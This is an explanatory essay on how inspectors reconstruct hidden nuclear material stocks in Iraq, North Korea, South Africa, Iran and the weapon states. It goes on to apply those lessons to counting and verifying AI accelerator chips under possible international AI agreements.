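Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. Its declared nuclear material was mostly fuel for research reactors at Tuwaitha, a large research centre near Baghdad. Inspectors came about twice a year, counted the fuel and found it all there, most recently in November 1990.

Iraq had meanwhile spent billions of dollars on a secret effort to enrich uranium and design a bomb, part of it under the code name Petrochemical 3. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up this work and gave the IAEA far wider powers of inspection than it has under any safeguards agreement. The first team arrived in May 1991. Iraqi staff readily showed it the pits where they had put nuclear material during the war and helped to verify the contents, and the early signs seemed good, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1992). In June, Iraqi officials kept the second team out of sites it asked to see.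 The inspectors then photographed a convoy of trucks carrying away large equipment, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

Photographs also helped to identify Iraq's main enrichment site, at Tarmiya. In an inspector's recollections published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, an expert who knew the wartime plants at Oak Ridge sorted pictures of the site into two piles, one for each of two buildings. He recognised the arrangement from Oak Ridge, and thought Iraq meant to enrich uranium to about 5% in the larger building, which had very high ceilings, and to higher levels in the smaller one.

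The machines were calutrons, which use large magnets to bend beams of uranium ions. The lighter uranium-235 ions follow a slightly tighter curve, and a collector catches them separately. The United States had given up the method after the Second World War because it used so much electricity and labour, and few analysts expected anyone to revive it. Inspectors who rely on a short list of production routes therefore need to include inefficient ones.

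In July 1991 Iraq admitted that it had an enrichment programme. According to a chronology in a United Nations document, the fourth inspection began on 27 July and covered Al Furat, where Iraq intended to make centrifuges, and Al Jesira, a plant for producing enrichment feed. The programme had produced little for its size. Iraq's calutrons had made roughly a kilogram of enriched uranium, nearly all of it far below weapons grade, and its chemists had separated a few grams of plutonium.

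Iraq's declared accounts balanced because its secret programme barely used declared material. The exception would have been a crash project that Iraq began in August 1990, after invading Kuwait, to extract HEU from its declared reactor fuel and make a bomb before inspectors could react. Air raids ended the project in January 1991. Inspectors would have found the fuel missing on a later visit, but they came only every six months and might have been too late.

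In *Timeline Iraq*, an article in the IAEA's own magazine, Baute (2004) credits the long, hard road in Iraq with strengthening the inspectorate. In the article's Spanish edition, the IAEA argues that if inspectors had had the Additional Protocol's powers in 1991, Iraq could not have done most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. This is persuasive for Tuwaitha, because the protocol lets inspectors ask to enter any building on a declared site. It is less so for Tarmiya, a separate site, because inspectors would first have needed some reason to ask about it.

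### North Korea, 1992

North Korea's safeguards agreement entered into force on 10 April 1992, and it submitted its initial report on 4 May, declaring about 100 grams of separated plutonium. It said workers had extracted the plutonium in 1990, in a single reprocessing campaign, from damaged fuel rods from a small reactor at Yongbyon. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste solutions at the reprocessing plant, which North Korea called the Radiochemical Laboratory. According to the IAEA, the plant was nearly complete.

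One campaign should leave plutonium of the same age and isotopic composition in both the product and the waste. The laboratories could work out the age, meaning the time since purification, from the decay of plutonium-241 into americium-241. In a sample analysed in mid-1992, the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 atoms would be about 0.05 if the plutonium had been purified one year earlier, about 0.10 if two years earlier, and about 0.16 if three. Laboratories can easily tell these ratios apart, even in traces on a cloth.

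The samples did not fit the declaration, because they pointed to several reprocessing campaigns and the IAEA found that the plutonium product and the waste did not match. North Korea must therefore have separated more plutonium than it had declared, but the analysis could not show whether the excess was grams or kilograms. In *North Korean Plutonium Production*, Albright (1994) used intelligence and inspection results to estimate that the country might have separated 6 to 13 kg.

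The reactor's heat output makes such a range plausible. At full power it produced 25 megawatts of heat. If it averaged 30% of full power (an invented figure) from 1986 to 1989, it released about 8,200 megawatt-days. At a little less than a gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, that gives 7 or 8 kg. The amount North Korea could have extracted depends on how much the reactor ran and how much fuel workers removed, and only North Korea's own records covered both.

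One way for inspectors to narrow the range was to measure the reprocessing waste. It contains fission products in proportion to the fuel dissolved, so inspectors could have used the total to estimate how much plutonium North Korea had separated. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites at Yongbyon that, judging by American satellite images, probably held undeclared waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT.

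Inspectors could also have checked the reactor's fuel. If the rods inside had been there since 1986, little fuel could have gone to the reprocessing plant. If workers had replaced the core in 1989, the rods would have released much less heat, which analysts could have seen from their fission products. To interpret the result, inspectors needed to know where in the core each rod had sat, because rods near the centre burn faster. In May 1994 North Korea began to unload the reactor without letting inspectors select and set aside the rods they wanted. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, warned that within days his agency might no longer be able to establish whether North Korea had diverted plutonium, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium* (1994) reported.

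An agreement with the United States later that year froze the main plants but postponed the question of past production. The IAEA wanted to monitor the nuclear waste in the meantime, because removing or altering it could destroy evidence of the programme's history, according to GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress. North Korea replied that the issue belonged to a later stage, which never came. In December 2002 North Korea disabled the IAEA's seals and cameras, and the IAEA reported the next month that it still could not verify the 1992 declaration. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006.

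Chemical analysis of small samples that North Korea itself had handed over showed within months that its declaration was false. But the analysis could not determine how much plutonium was hidden without the missing records, waste and fuel.

### South Africa, 1991 to 2010

South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 and submitted its initial report that autumn. The report listed HEU but did not mention that it had come from bombs. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had built six nuclear devices and dismantled them before joining the treaty.

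The HEU came from one pilot enrichment plant near Pretoria, which first produced it in 1978 and closed in 1990. To work out how much the plant could have made, inspectors went through its operating records, spoke to former staff and measured the uranium left over. An accident in 1979 had stopped production for almost two years, so the total was smaller than the plant's capacity alone would have suggested.

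At first the uranium-235 balance did not close. One reason is that a small error in the recorded enrichment of the tails causes a large error in the estimate of HEU produced. Six gun-type bombs with roughly 55 kg of HEU each would need about 330 kg, or 12 significant quantities at 90% enrichment. If the plant left 0.3% uranium-235 in its tails, making that much HEU would have produced about 72 tonnes of tails. If the true figure was 0.27%, the tails hold 21 kg less uranium-235 than the records imply, and that could have gone into HEU instead. The old records of the tails were poor, so inspectors and plant staff remeasured many of the containers, and the gap shrank. In 1993 the IAEA concluded that the HEU the plant could have produced was consistent with the declaration.

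South Africa brought an Additional Protocol into force in 2002 and first received the broader conclusion in 2010, 19 years after its initial report. Accounting was probably not the only cause of the delay. In 2004 investigators found that South African companies had been making enrichment equipment for Libya as part of the Khan network, so the IAEA had to examine recent private activity as well as the old state programme.

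The South African case went well because of conditions that other states may not share. The government wanted to be believed and offered inspectors access to any place, within reason. It had kept the production records, even though officials had destroyed many weapon documents. The plant was small and had already closed. Outsiders can't easily judge how precise the final estimate was, because only very high-level summaries of the inspections are readily available, according to a former inspector's study for the Stockholm peace research institute (SIPRI 2023).

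### Why the weapon states cannot prove the size of their stocks

The Acheson–Lilienthal committee proposed international control in 1946, when the United States had material for only a handful of bombs and no other country had any. By 1955 the United States had about 2,400 warheads and the Soviet Union about 200. If the United States had then agreed to give up every weapon but hidden 5% of them, it would have kept about 120.

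Both governments accepted that year that inspectors could not rule this out. In its disarmament proposal of 10 May 1955, the Soviet Union acknowledged that a state could evade international control and make nuclear weapons in secret even under a formal agreement. At the Geneva summit in July, President Dwight Eisenhower told the Soviet leaders that the United States had found no inspection method that could confirm that nuclear weapons had been eliminated, and that it knew of no other nation that had found one. American proposals then moved towards a halt to new production, which inspectors can check at the plants without knowing how much material a state made before.

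The United States has since published more about its production than any other nuclear-armed state, and its figures show how large the problem is. The Department of Energy's *Plutonium: The First 50 Years* (1996) accounts for the plutonium the government acquired between 1944 and 1994.

| Plutonium | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Acquired | 111.4 |
| Used in wartime and in nuclear tests | 3.4 |
| Sent to waste | 3.4 |
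| Inventory differences | 2.8 |
| Consumed by fission and other reactions | 1.2 |
| Sent to foreign countries | 0.7 |
| Lost to decay and other transfers | 0.4 |
| Sent to American civilian industry | 0.1 |
| Still in stock in 1994 | 99.5 |

The figures are rounded, so they do not add up exactly. "Inventory difference" is the American term for material unaccounted for. The 2.8 tonnes is equal to 350 significant quantities. In 2012 the department lowered the figure to 2.4 tonnes, or 300 significant quantities, which is still more separated plutonium than Israel, Pakistan and North Korea together are thought to hold. *Highly Enriched Uranium: Striking a Balance*, the department's history of HEU, finished in 2001 and released in 2006, gives an inventory difference of 3.2 tonnes of uranium-235, or 128 significant quantities.

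The department attributes most of these gaps to crude measurements in the early decades, material stuck in equipment and poor estimates of waste. The explanation is reasonable, since the plants worked in a hurry and reprocessing error alone could produce a gap of a few per cent. But a foreign inspector would have to take it largely on trust, and these accounts come from a government that was trying to be accurate. Inspectors of Russia's stock would have to start from much rougher estimates.

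Physicists have worked out ways to check past production without relying on the records. Neutrons in a reactor slowly change trace impurities in its graphite, such as boron and titanium. The ratio of the isotopes that remain shows roughly how many neutrons passed through over the reactor's life, and so how much plutonium it could have made. Steve Fetter of the University of Maryland proposed this method in 1993 and called it "nuclear archaeology". It would work best in a country with a few small reactors. If a state had made 100 tonnes and inspectors could estimate that to within 5%, it could still hide 5 tonnes, or 625 significant quantities. A state could also demolish its reactors before inspectors sampled the graphite.

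### Evidence from outside the accounts

A material balance cannot reveal what a state never recorded, so the IAEA looks for signs that undeclared production would leave elsewhere. It uses complementary access and buys commercial satellite images. The images show new buildings, power lines, cooling equipment and traffic, and can show whether someone has demolished a building after inspectors asked about it, but they do not show what is inside a hall.

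Trade records can show what a state has bought. When a state reports an export of specialised equipment under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA can ask the importer to confirm it. If the buyer has not declared the equipment, the discrepancy needs an explanation. After the Khan network was exposed, the IAEA also set up a team to analyse procurement, and some companies voluntarily tell it about suspicious enquiries. The method depends on information from sellers, so it works poorly against a state that makes its own parts.

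Inspectors use environmental sampling to look for the uranium or plutonium itself. An inspector wipes a cotton cloth about ten centimetres square over a machine, a door frame or a window sill and seals it in a bag. The IAEA then sends it to a laboratory, usually with several others and without naming the place they came from. The agency made the method routine in 1996, after it had proved useful in Iraq and North Korea. US analysts had reportedly found traces of enriched uranium on the clothes of foreign hostages Iraq had held at Tuwaitha.

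Plants that process uranium release dust, however careful the staff are. A uranium dioxide particle a thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about 6 trillionths of a gram but contains about 13 billion uranium atoms. If the uranium is natural, some 90 million of these are uranium-235, enough for a mass spectrometer to measure the ratio of the isotopes. That ratio hardly changes over decades, and cleaning a building rarely removes every particle.

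Analysts measure particles one at a time because an average can hide the evidence. Suppose a cloth picks up a million particles of natural uranium and ten particles of HEU at 90%, all of the same size. The sample's average enrichment would rise from 0.7200% to 0.7209%, which a laboratory could easily mistake for measurement error. Measuring any one of the ten particles would reveal the HEU at once. The hard part is finding those ten among the million, so laboratories scan the dust automatically.

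Inspectors took samples at Dair Alzour in Syria in June 2008, nine months after Israel bombed the site. Syria had already cleared the ruins and put up a new building, but the samples still contained particles of chemically processed uranium. Inspectors also found processed uranium in samples they took in 2020 at two places in Iran, near Varamin and Marivan, where Iran is thought to have worked on nuclear projects until about 2003. Both were among the four undeclared locations that the IAEA assessed in May 2025. According to the Arms Control Association, the IAEA concluded that three of the four had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s.

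Particles show that material was present, but inspectors can learn little from them about how much there was, who put it there or when. In 2003 inspectors found HEU particles on Iranian centrifuge equipment, although Iran said it had never enriched uranium. Iran attributed the particles to imported second-hand parts. In 2005 Pakistan sent the IAEA some centrifuge parts for comparison, and the results largely supported Iran's explanation for much of the HEU. The contamination still contradicted Iran's earlier claim that it had built its centrifuges without foreign help. Syria suggested that the uranium particles found at Dair Alzour came from Israeli missiles, which the IAEA thought unlikely.

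### Iran's enriched uranium since June 2025

Inspectors could not fully reconstruct Iran's nuclear past, including the discrepancy at Jaber Ibn Hayan, but they had measured its declared stock closely. In June 2025 they could no longer account for the declared stock either.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates Iran's enriched uranium as of 13 June 2025 at 9,874.9 kg. Of this, 834.4 kg was in solid and other forms, and the rest was hexafluoride. The right-hand columns below are upper limits, calculated as if each batch were at the top of its range.

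| Enrichment | Uranium (kg) | Contained uranium-235 (kg) | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 | 48 | 0.6 |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 | 301 | 4.0 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 | 37 | 1.5 |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 | 265 | 10.6 |

For the most enriched material the sum is

$$440.9 \times 0.60 = 264.5 \text{ kg of uranium-235}, \qquad \frac{264.5}{25} \approx 10.6.$$

Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg, and the IAEA estimated the remaining 8 kg from Iran's declarations and the plants' past operating records. Those 8 kg contain at most 4.8 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity, so the opening figure was reliable.

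Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and the United States struck three nuclear sites there on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on steps to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November, the day the Board of Governors passed a resolution asking for a full account of the stockpile.

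*Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the IAEA should, by its own standards, check such material every month. By November 2026 the agency had not done so for 17 months, and it could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had, in what form or where. Iran had also not told the agency what had happened to the stock, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

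The IAEA has some evidence about where part of the stock may be. Before the war, it had observed material enriched to 20% and 60% stored in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said in March 2026 that he believed a significant amount of the 60% uranium was there, according to Reuters. In early February 2026, satellite images had shown regular vehicle traffic around the entrance, but they could not show whether the vehicles carried uranium. The IAEA asked to check the inventory, and Iran replied that the complex had come under illegal attack. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) names other places where uranium may be buried, including Fordow, a tunnel built in 2007 at Natanz, and a mountain site nearby.

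Iran also has a declared enrichment plant that inspectors cannot find. It told the IAEA about the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Diplomats told Reuters they believed the plant was in the Isfahan tunnels, but a senior diplomat said its location and status remained unknown. In February 2026 the IAEA offered to examine the design documents in Tehran if it could not visit the plant, but by November it had seen neither. The IAEA does not know whether the plant contains nuclear material.

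In February 2026, Iran told the IAEA that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" and inconsistent with its essential security. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. In June, *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Tehran would admit inspectors to the sites only after a final deal with Washington. In November, Iran said that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening its nuclear facilities. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and asked the IAEA to protect confidential information. It reaffirmed its "firm commitment" to resume safeguards when conditions allow.

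The security argument has some force, because if Iran tells the IAEA exactly where its HEU is, it must expect the two countries that bombed its plants to want that information, and one of them, the United States, sits on the agency's Board of Governors. But the IAEA holds that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, and the United States, Britain, France and Germany cite Grossi's view that no technical obstacle now keeps inspectors away. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power reactor in June and September 2026, which shows that they can work in Iran despite the threats. However, Bushehr uses Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%, and it is the site where Iran has the least to hide and the least to lose from disclosure.

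In 17 months, less than half a milligram of the uranium-235 in the 60% stock decayed, and no bomb, fire or collapsed tunnel could have destroyed the rest. Iran may still have it in containers, may have enriched or converted some of it, or may have lost some when containers broke. Escaping hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air and leaves the uranium behind as a solid on walls, in rubble or in soil. The 440.9 kg of uranium would make about 650 kg of hexafluoride, which takes up roughly 130 litres as a solid. Inspectors can infer from conservation that this material still exists in some form, but not which country, building or container it is in.

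If inspectors return and find intact containers, they can weigh them, measure the enrichment and compare the total with the figure for June 2025. Material from broken containers would be much harder to account for. Suppose Iran reports that 100 kg of the 60% uranium, which contains 60 kg of uranium-235, lies scattered in a collapsed tunnel. An error of 25%, the IAEA's figure for waste, would be 15 kg of uranium-235, more than half a significant quantity. A thief or the state could take that much, and the claim of dispersal would hide the loss. Furlong's *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'* reports that former officials who negotiated with Iran stress that success depends on the scale and scope of inspectors' access.

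The June 2025 figure covers only material that existed then. If Iran has enriched uranium since, at the Isfahan plant or elsewhere, inspectors have no record of the feed or the product, and they had lost count of the centrifuges years earlier. Their records of nuclear material also had gaps before the war. Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021, and when it removed monitoring equipment in June 2022, the agency lost continuity of knowledge over Iran's yellowcake and heavy water, which the IAEA (2025) says it will not be able to restore. The strikes destroyed plants that convert natural uranium for enrichment (Rauf 2025, *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*), so new feed would be hard to make. A secret plant could instead use the hexafluoride enriched up to 5%, which contains 6 tonnes of uranium and which inspectors have also not seen since June 2025.

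## Counting AI accelerators: no conservation law and a short life

Inspectors who return to Iran will have to account for both its enriched uranium and its centrifuges, and they will start with a far better figure for the uranium. This matters for AI agreements because an accelerator is more like a centrifuge than like uranium.

### Is a chip like uranium or like a centrifuge?

Proposals to count accelerators often start from an analogy with uranium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison in an appendix. Mining uranium corresponds to making chips, and enriching it corresponds to training a model, the long computation that gives the model its abilities. All four steps are slow and expensive, and inspectors could monitor them.

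Sastry and colleagues concede in a footnote that the parallel is inexact. In AI, the material being processed is data, and the chip does the processing. A chip is therefore closer to a centrifuge, and a data centre, the building that houses and cools thousands of chips, is closer to an enrichment plant.

The footnote is the better guide for inspectors. They can check that the uranium in a centrifuge plant balances without knowing how many centrifuges enriched it, but no similar equation lets them check the number of centrifuges.

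In November 2025 the Board of Governors asked for an account of Iran's uranium and an inventory of its centrifuges. In its reply of June 2026, the IAEA gave the amount of uranium as of a year earlier to the tenth of a kilogram, but it had no current information on centrifuges. Its inspectors have had no access since February 2021 to the workshops where Iran makes the parts and assembles and tests the machines. Until June 2025 they could still count the centrifuges installed at the declared enrichment plants, but they could not tell how many more the workshops had made or where Iran had put them.

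Uranium accounting could not fill this gap. Inspectors can calculate from a plant's feed, product and tails how much separative work it has done, and therefore the minimum number of machines that must have run. But this calculation misses centrifuges in crates, which do no separative work, and centrifuges in a secret hall, which enrich only uranium that the inspectors have never seen.

Accelerators are harder still to account for, because the data that passes through them can be copied and so has no fixed quantity. A trained model is a file that its developer can copy or delete, and its size shows little about how much computation went into it. Sastry and colleagues point out that chips are also harder to detect at a port than nuclear material, because they are not radioactive.

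### The chip ledger

Inspectors could still keep accounts of the chips themselves. A chip ledger records the accelerators that a country makes, moves and retires:

$$\text{opening stock} + \text{made} + \text{imported} - \text{exported} - \text{retired} = \text{what should be there}.$$

This has the same form as the book inventory in a material balance, but the terms behave differently.

| Term | Nuclear material | AI accelerators |
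|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | Inspectors measure it, with some error | Inspectors can count it exactly, if they know where all the chips are |
| Made | Physics ties output to the uranium that went in | Common raw materials set no useful limit on output |
| Imported, exported | Both states report the weight | Serial numbers should match, but many chips pass through resellers |
| Retired | Write-offs other than fission and decay leave the atoms somewhere | Destruction can leave nothing that identifies the chip |
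| What should be there | Inspectors compare it with a measurement | Inspectors compare it with a count |

Chips are easier to count than fissile material because each one has a serial number. A data centre is therefore like a store of fuel assemblies, where the difference between the ledger and the count should be exactly zero. Sampling also works well. Suppose a state lists 16 million chips and 80,000 are not where it says they are. By the formula the IAEA uses for items, if inspectors ask to see about 460 chips picked at random from the list, they have a 90% chance of asking for at least one that is missing.

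Chip inspectors can still be shown fakes, just as nuclear inspectors can be shown dummy fuel assemblies. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports the allegation that the men replaced servers already sent to China with non-working copies carrying the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection.

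Inspectors can tell a real chip from a copy by switching it on and testing it. Each advanced AI chip contains a unique cryptographic key, which it can use to answer a challenge that a copy cannot. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers as a quick screen and using this test as confirmation.

The key can also help show where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers over fibre within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 km from the server. Developers have built a rough version for the H100, and Nvidia is working on its own. If the system assumes ordinary internet speeds, however, someone with a fast private line can make a chip appear closer than it is. Someone who controls one of the trusted servers can also fake the timings.

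Above all, a chip can reply only if it is switched on and connected. It cannot reply if it is in a warehouse, in a secret data centre with no outside connection, or melted down.

Avellar and Grunewald also propose that officials enforcing export controls pick chips at random by serial number and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or consulate. An owner who had smuggled the chips abroad would struggle to get them back in time. The check needs a central registry of chips, which does not yet exist. American export records show what companies have shipped, but not what is in a given building now.

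### Making and scrapping chips

A chip factory leaves nothing comparable to the tonnes of tails from an enrichment plant. The main piece of silicon in an H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and, at the usual wafer thickness, weighs about 1.5 grams. The silicon in 80,000 of them weighs about 120 kg, a tiny amount compared with what industry uses for other purposes. Some chips on a wafer are defective, so a factory could report good chips as rejects. Inspectors would have to rely on monitoring the factory, its records and its suppliers.

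The "retired" entry may be the easiest to abuse. Inspectors can measure discarded uranium, however poorly. But if a state reports shredding 10,000 worn-out H100s and shows inspectors a skip full of fragments, the fragments might come from 10,000 H100s, or from 2,000 H100s and a load of old graphics cards.

Inspectors can prevent this if they arrive before the shredding, test the chips and watch the shredder run. They cannot when chips are lost in a fire or an air raid. If a bomb hit a data centre with 50,000 chips, its owner could claim that all of them had burned, and nobody could easily prove that 10,000 had been removed the week before.

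### What a gap of half a per cent amounts to

The research group Epoch AI has produced the best public estimates of the world's accelerators. It measures them in H100-equivalents, or multiples of one H100 chip's computing power. According to its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, out of about 20 million sold.

Suppose that a world ledger showed an unexplained difference of 0.5%, which is the error that the IAEA expects for plutonium at a fuel factory:

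$$16{,}000{,}000 \times 0.005 = 80{,}000 \text{ H100-equivalents}.$$

That is 80,000 H100s, or fewer chips of a newer type. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that the chip company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's accelerators, called TPUs, in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. Each TPU therefore matches about 2.5 H100s, so 32,000 TPUs would make up the gap.

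A ledger therefore must record both the number of chips and their total in H100-equivalents, much as uranium accounts record both total uranium and uranium-235. If someone took 1,000 of these TPUs and left 1,000 H100s in their place, the number of chips would still balance, but 1,500 H100-equivalents would be missing.

The estimate of the world's stock is far less precise than 0.5%. Nobody has counted the 4 million H100-equivalents that are sold but not operating, a quantity fifty times the gap in the example. Epoch AI assumes that buyers take about three months to start using new chips.

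The sales figure is inferred too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* lists its evidence as earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' coverage and press reports. Nvidia does not consistently break down its sales by chip, so Epoch AI divides the revenue among chip types and uses their prices to estimate how many were sold. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware for data centres was $102.3 billion. At illustrative average prices of $30,000 and $25,000, that would be about 3.4 million and 4.1 million chips respectively, a difference of almost 700,000.

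Manufacturers' own records would be much better, and a treaty could require them. They would show how many chips left the factory but not always where the chips went. Avellar and Grunewald describe how Nvidia and the server makers sell partly through a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world.

If a state hid part of its opening stock, the omission would cancel out of every later balance, just as it does with plutonium.

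### How long accelerators last

Retirement figures would be easier to check if inspectors knew how often chips fail. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) analyses two and a half years of error records from 1,168 Nvidia chips in Delta, an American supercomputer. Avellar and Grunewald cite a physical replacement rate of about 0.45% a year for the 1,056 of them that fall under export controls. At that rate, operators worldwide would replace the equivalent of 72,000 H100s a year, nearly the size of the gap in the example.

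The 0.45% annual failure rate is uncertain because it rests on so few failures. At that rate, 1,056 chips would need only about 12 replacements in two and a half years, so the small sample alone means the true rate could be anywhere between roughly 0.2% and 0.8%. A state with a million chips that had 4,500 failures in a year could report 7,500 and keep the other 3,000 chips, and inspectors could not call the number implausible. Chips that run at full load in a large training cluster may also fail more often than those in a research computer.

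Most accelerators probably leave service because better ones replace them. The H100 came out in late 2022. By January 2026 it brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, and the newer B300 brought in most of it, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. A model thus stays on the market for about three years.

An accelerator's working life is longer. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power on long contracts, so the chips stay in its fleet for several years while newer ones arrive. Large cloud companies commonly spread the cost of their servers over about five or six years.

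### Does a hidden stock fade?

Plutonium hidden in a bunker is still plutonium after fifty years, but a hidden stock of chips matters less each year if everyone else keeps buying. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6× in a year. At that pace, a hidden stock's share of the total would halve about every nine months. A stock of 80,000 H100s would fall from 0.5% of the total to 0.19% after one year and to 0.03% after three.

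The same growth shortens the history that inspectors have to reconstruct. With steady growth of 2.6 times a year, all the chips sold more than three years ago hold less than 6% of today's computing power. Chip inspectors could therefore concentrate on the last few years, whereas inspectors of Russia's plutonium have to go back to the 1940s. The older chips would still not be negligible, because 6% of 16 million H100-equivalents is more than 900,000.

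If a state has already scrapped a batch of chips, inspectors have little evidence besides records. In South Africa and North Korea they could sample tails and waste, but scrapped chips leave nothing comparable, and inspectors cannot tell from a shredded chip when it stopped working. The short life of chips therefore makes an old hidden stock less dangerous, but it also makes a state's claims about its past stock harder to test.

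Verifiers may also be unable to rely on obsolescence, because hidden chips lose their share only as the world's stock grows, and an AI agreement might aim to stop that growth. If states agreed to make no more accelerators, the 80,000 hidden chips would remain about 0.5% of the world's stock as long as hidden and declared chips wore out at the same rate. If 0.45% of the hidden chips failed each year, more than 95% would still work after ten years, though failures would probably rise with age.

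The chips also become less powerful only relative to newer ones. An H100 performs as many operations in its fifth year as in its first, and developers keep finding ways to train a given model with fewer operations. Sastry and colleagues expect abilities that only the richest developers can afford at first to spread to others with less computing power. A stock too small to matter when a state hid it could therefore matter later. A plutonium stock becomes more useful in this way only to the extent that bomb designers learn to use less of it.

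### Computing on someone else's chips

A ledger of the chips inside a country does not show who uses them. The developers of the most advanced models rent much of their computing power from other companies, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates the capacity that five leading developers use or rent, regardless of who owns the chips.

A government can rent in the same way. It could hold exactly the chips in its ledger, admit inspectors to every data centre on its territory, and still train a forbidden model on 80,000 chips in another country. It could then bring the model home as a file. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers set during training, takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A state that had its uranium enriched abroad would have to ship the uranium home, and both countries would have to report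 the shipment.

Inspectors would need a second set of accounts that records who uses the chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of the computing capacity that cloud companies provide to their customers. They rate the method as moderately effective and relatively invasive. A customer who wanted to escape notice could split the work among several providers and order through shell companies, since a model does not have to be trained in one building.

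Audits of this kind also help only where the host country takes part. An IAEA inspector can largely ignore a country that has no nuclear material, but a country outside an AI agreement could rent its large data centres to a state that has made extensive commitments under it.

### Baker's scheme for chip accounts

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how inspectors might verify a chip ledger. Under the treaty Baker imagines, each state would report its advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to an international organisation, giving each chip's identifier, technical specifications and location. Chips suitable for data centres would be allowed only in factories, data centres, storage sites, scrapping plants or, for a limited time, in transit.

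Inspectors would then try to close each route by which chips could leave the accounts.

| Route | How inspectors could detect it |
|---|---|
| A declared factory makes more chips than it reports | Instruments on the machines, checks on materials bought and on everything that leaves the site |
| A declared factory hides extra machines | Searches for undeclared equipment and secret rooms |
| A state builds a secret factory | Satellite images, suppliers' sales records, inspections of suspect sites |
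| Chips leave a data centre or store | Random checks of identifiers, cameras |
| Chips disappear in transit | Cameras during the journey, checks on arrival |
| A state keeps chips that it reported as melted | Inspectors and cameras at the scrapping plant, or storage until the chips are obsolete |

An operator who could not produce a chip might claim that it had left the day before, so Baker would require data centres to keep each chip for a minimum time. During an inspection, guards at the exits would stop staff from moving undeclared chips between rooms. The rule that chips must wait in storage before being scrapped deals with false records of melted chips without any test of the remains, but it depends on newer chips outperforming the old ones in the meantime.

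As a second line of defence, inspectors would use satellite images, records of data-centre equipment purchases and visits to suspect buildings to look for chips that had already reached a hidden place. Baker counts at least five layers of defence against hidden chips and tentatively calls the system highly reliable.

Baker also estimated that if the world had 2.5 billion chips and a violation needed 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year, inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detecting it. By Baker's rough count, the IAEA examines perhaps 165,000 items and seals a year. The two tasks are therefore of similar size, even though 2.5 billion is more than a hundred times the number of chips implied by the 2025 estimate of operating capacity.

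Baker's argument for optimism covers only chips made after inspectors arrive. It holds that chips could not have reached a secret site because inspectors would have noticed them leaving the factory, the data centre or the lorry. It does not account for the 20 million H100-equivalents that companies had sold without inspection by the end of 2025. The sampling estimate also misses undeclared chips, since inspectors can pick only chips that are on the list.

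Nuclear history is not entirely reassuring about the second line of defence either. Baker looked at four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. The IAEA's ordinary procedures did not find the facilities first in any of them. It learned of those in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had special powers after a war.

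### From counting chips to accounting for their use

Two years later, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) placed the chip accounts within a larger verification scheme. The scheme includes checks on the declared use of large numbers of chips and checks that no undeclared use exists. To rule out undeclared use, inspectors have to account for all the work done by known chips and establish that nobody has a large hidden collection.

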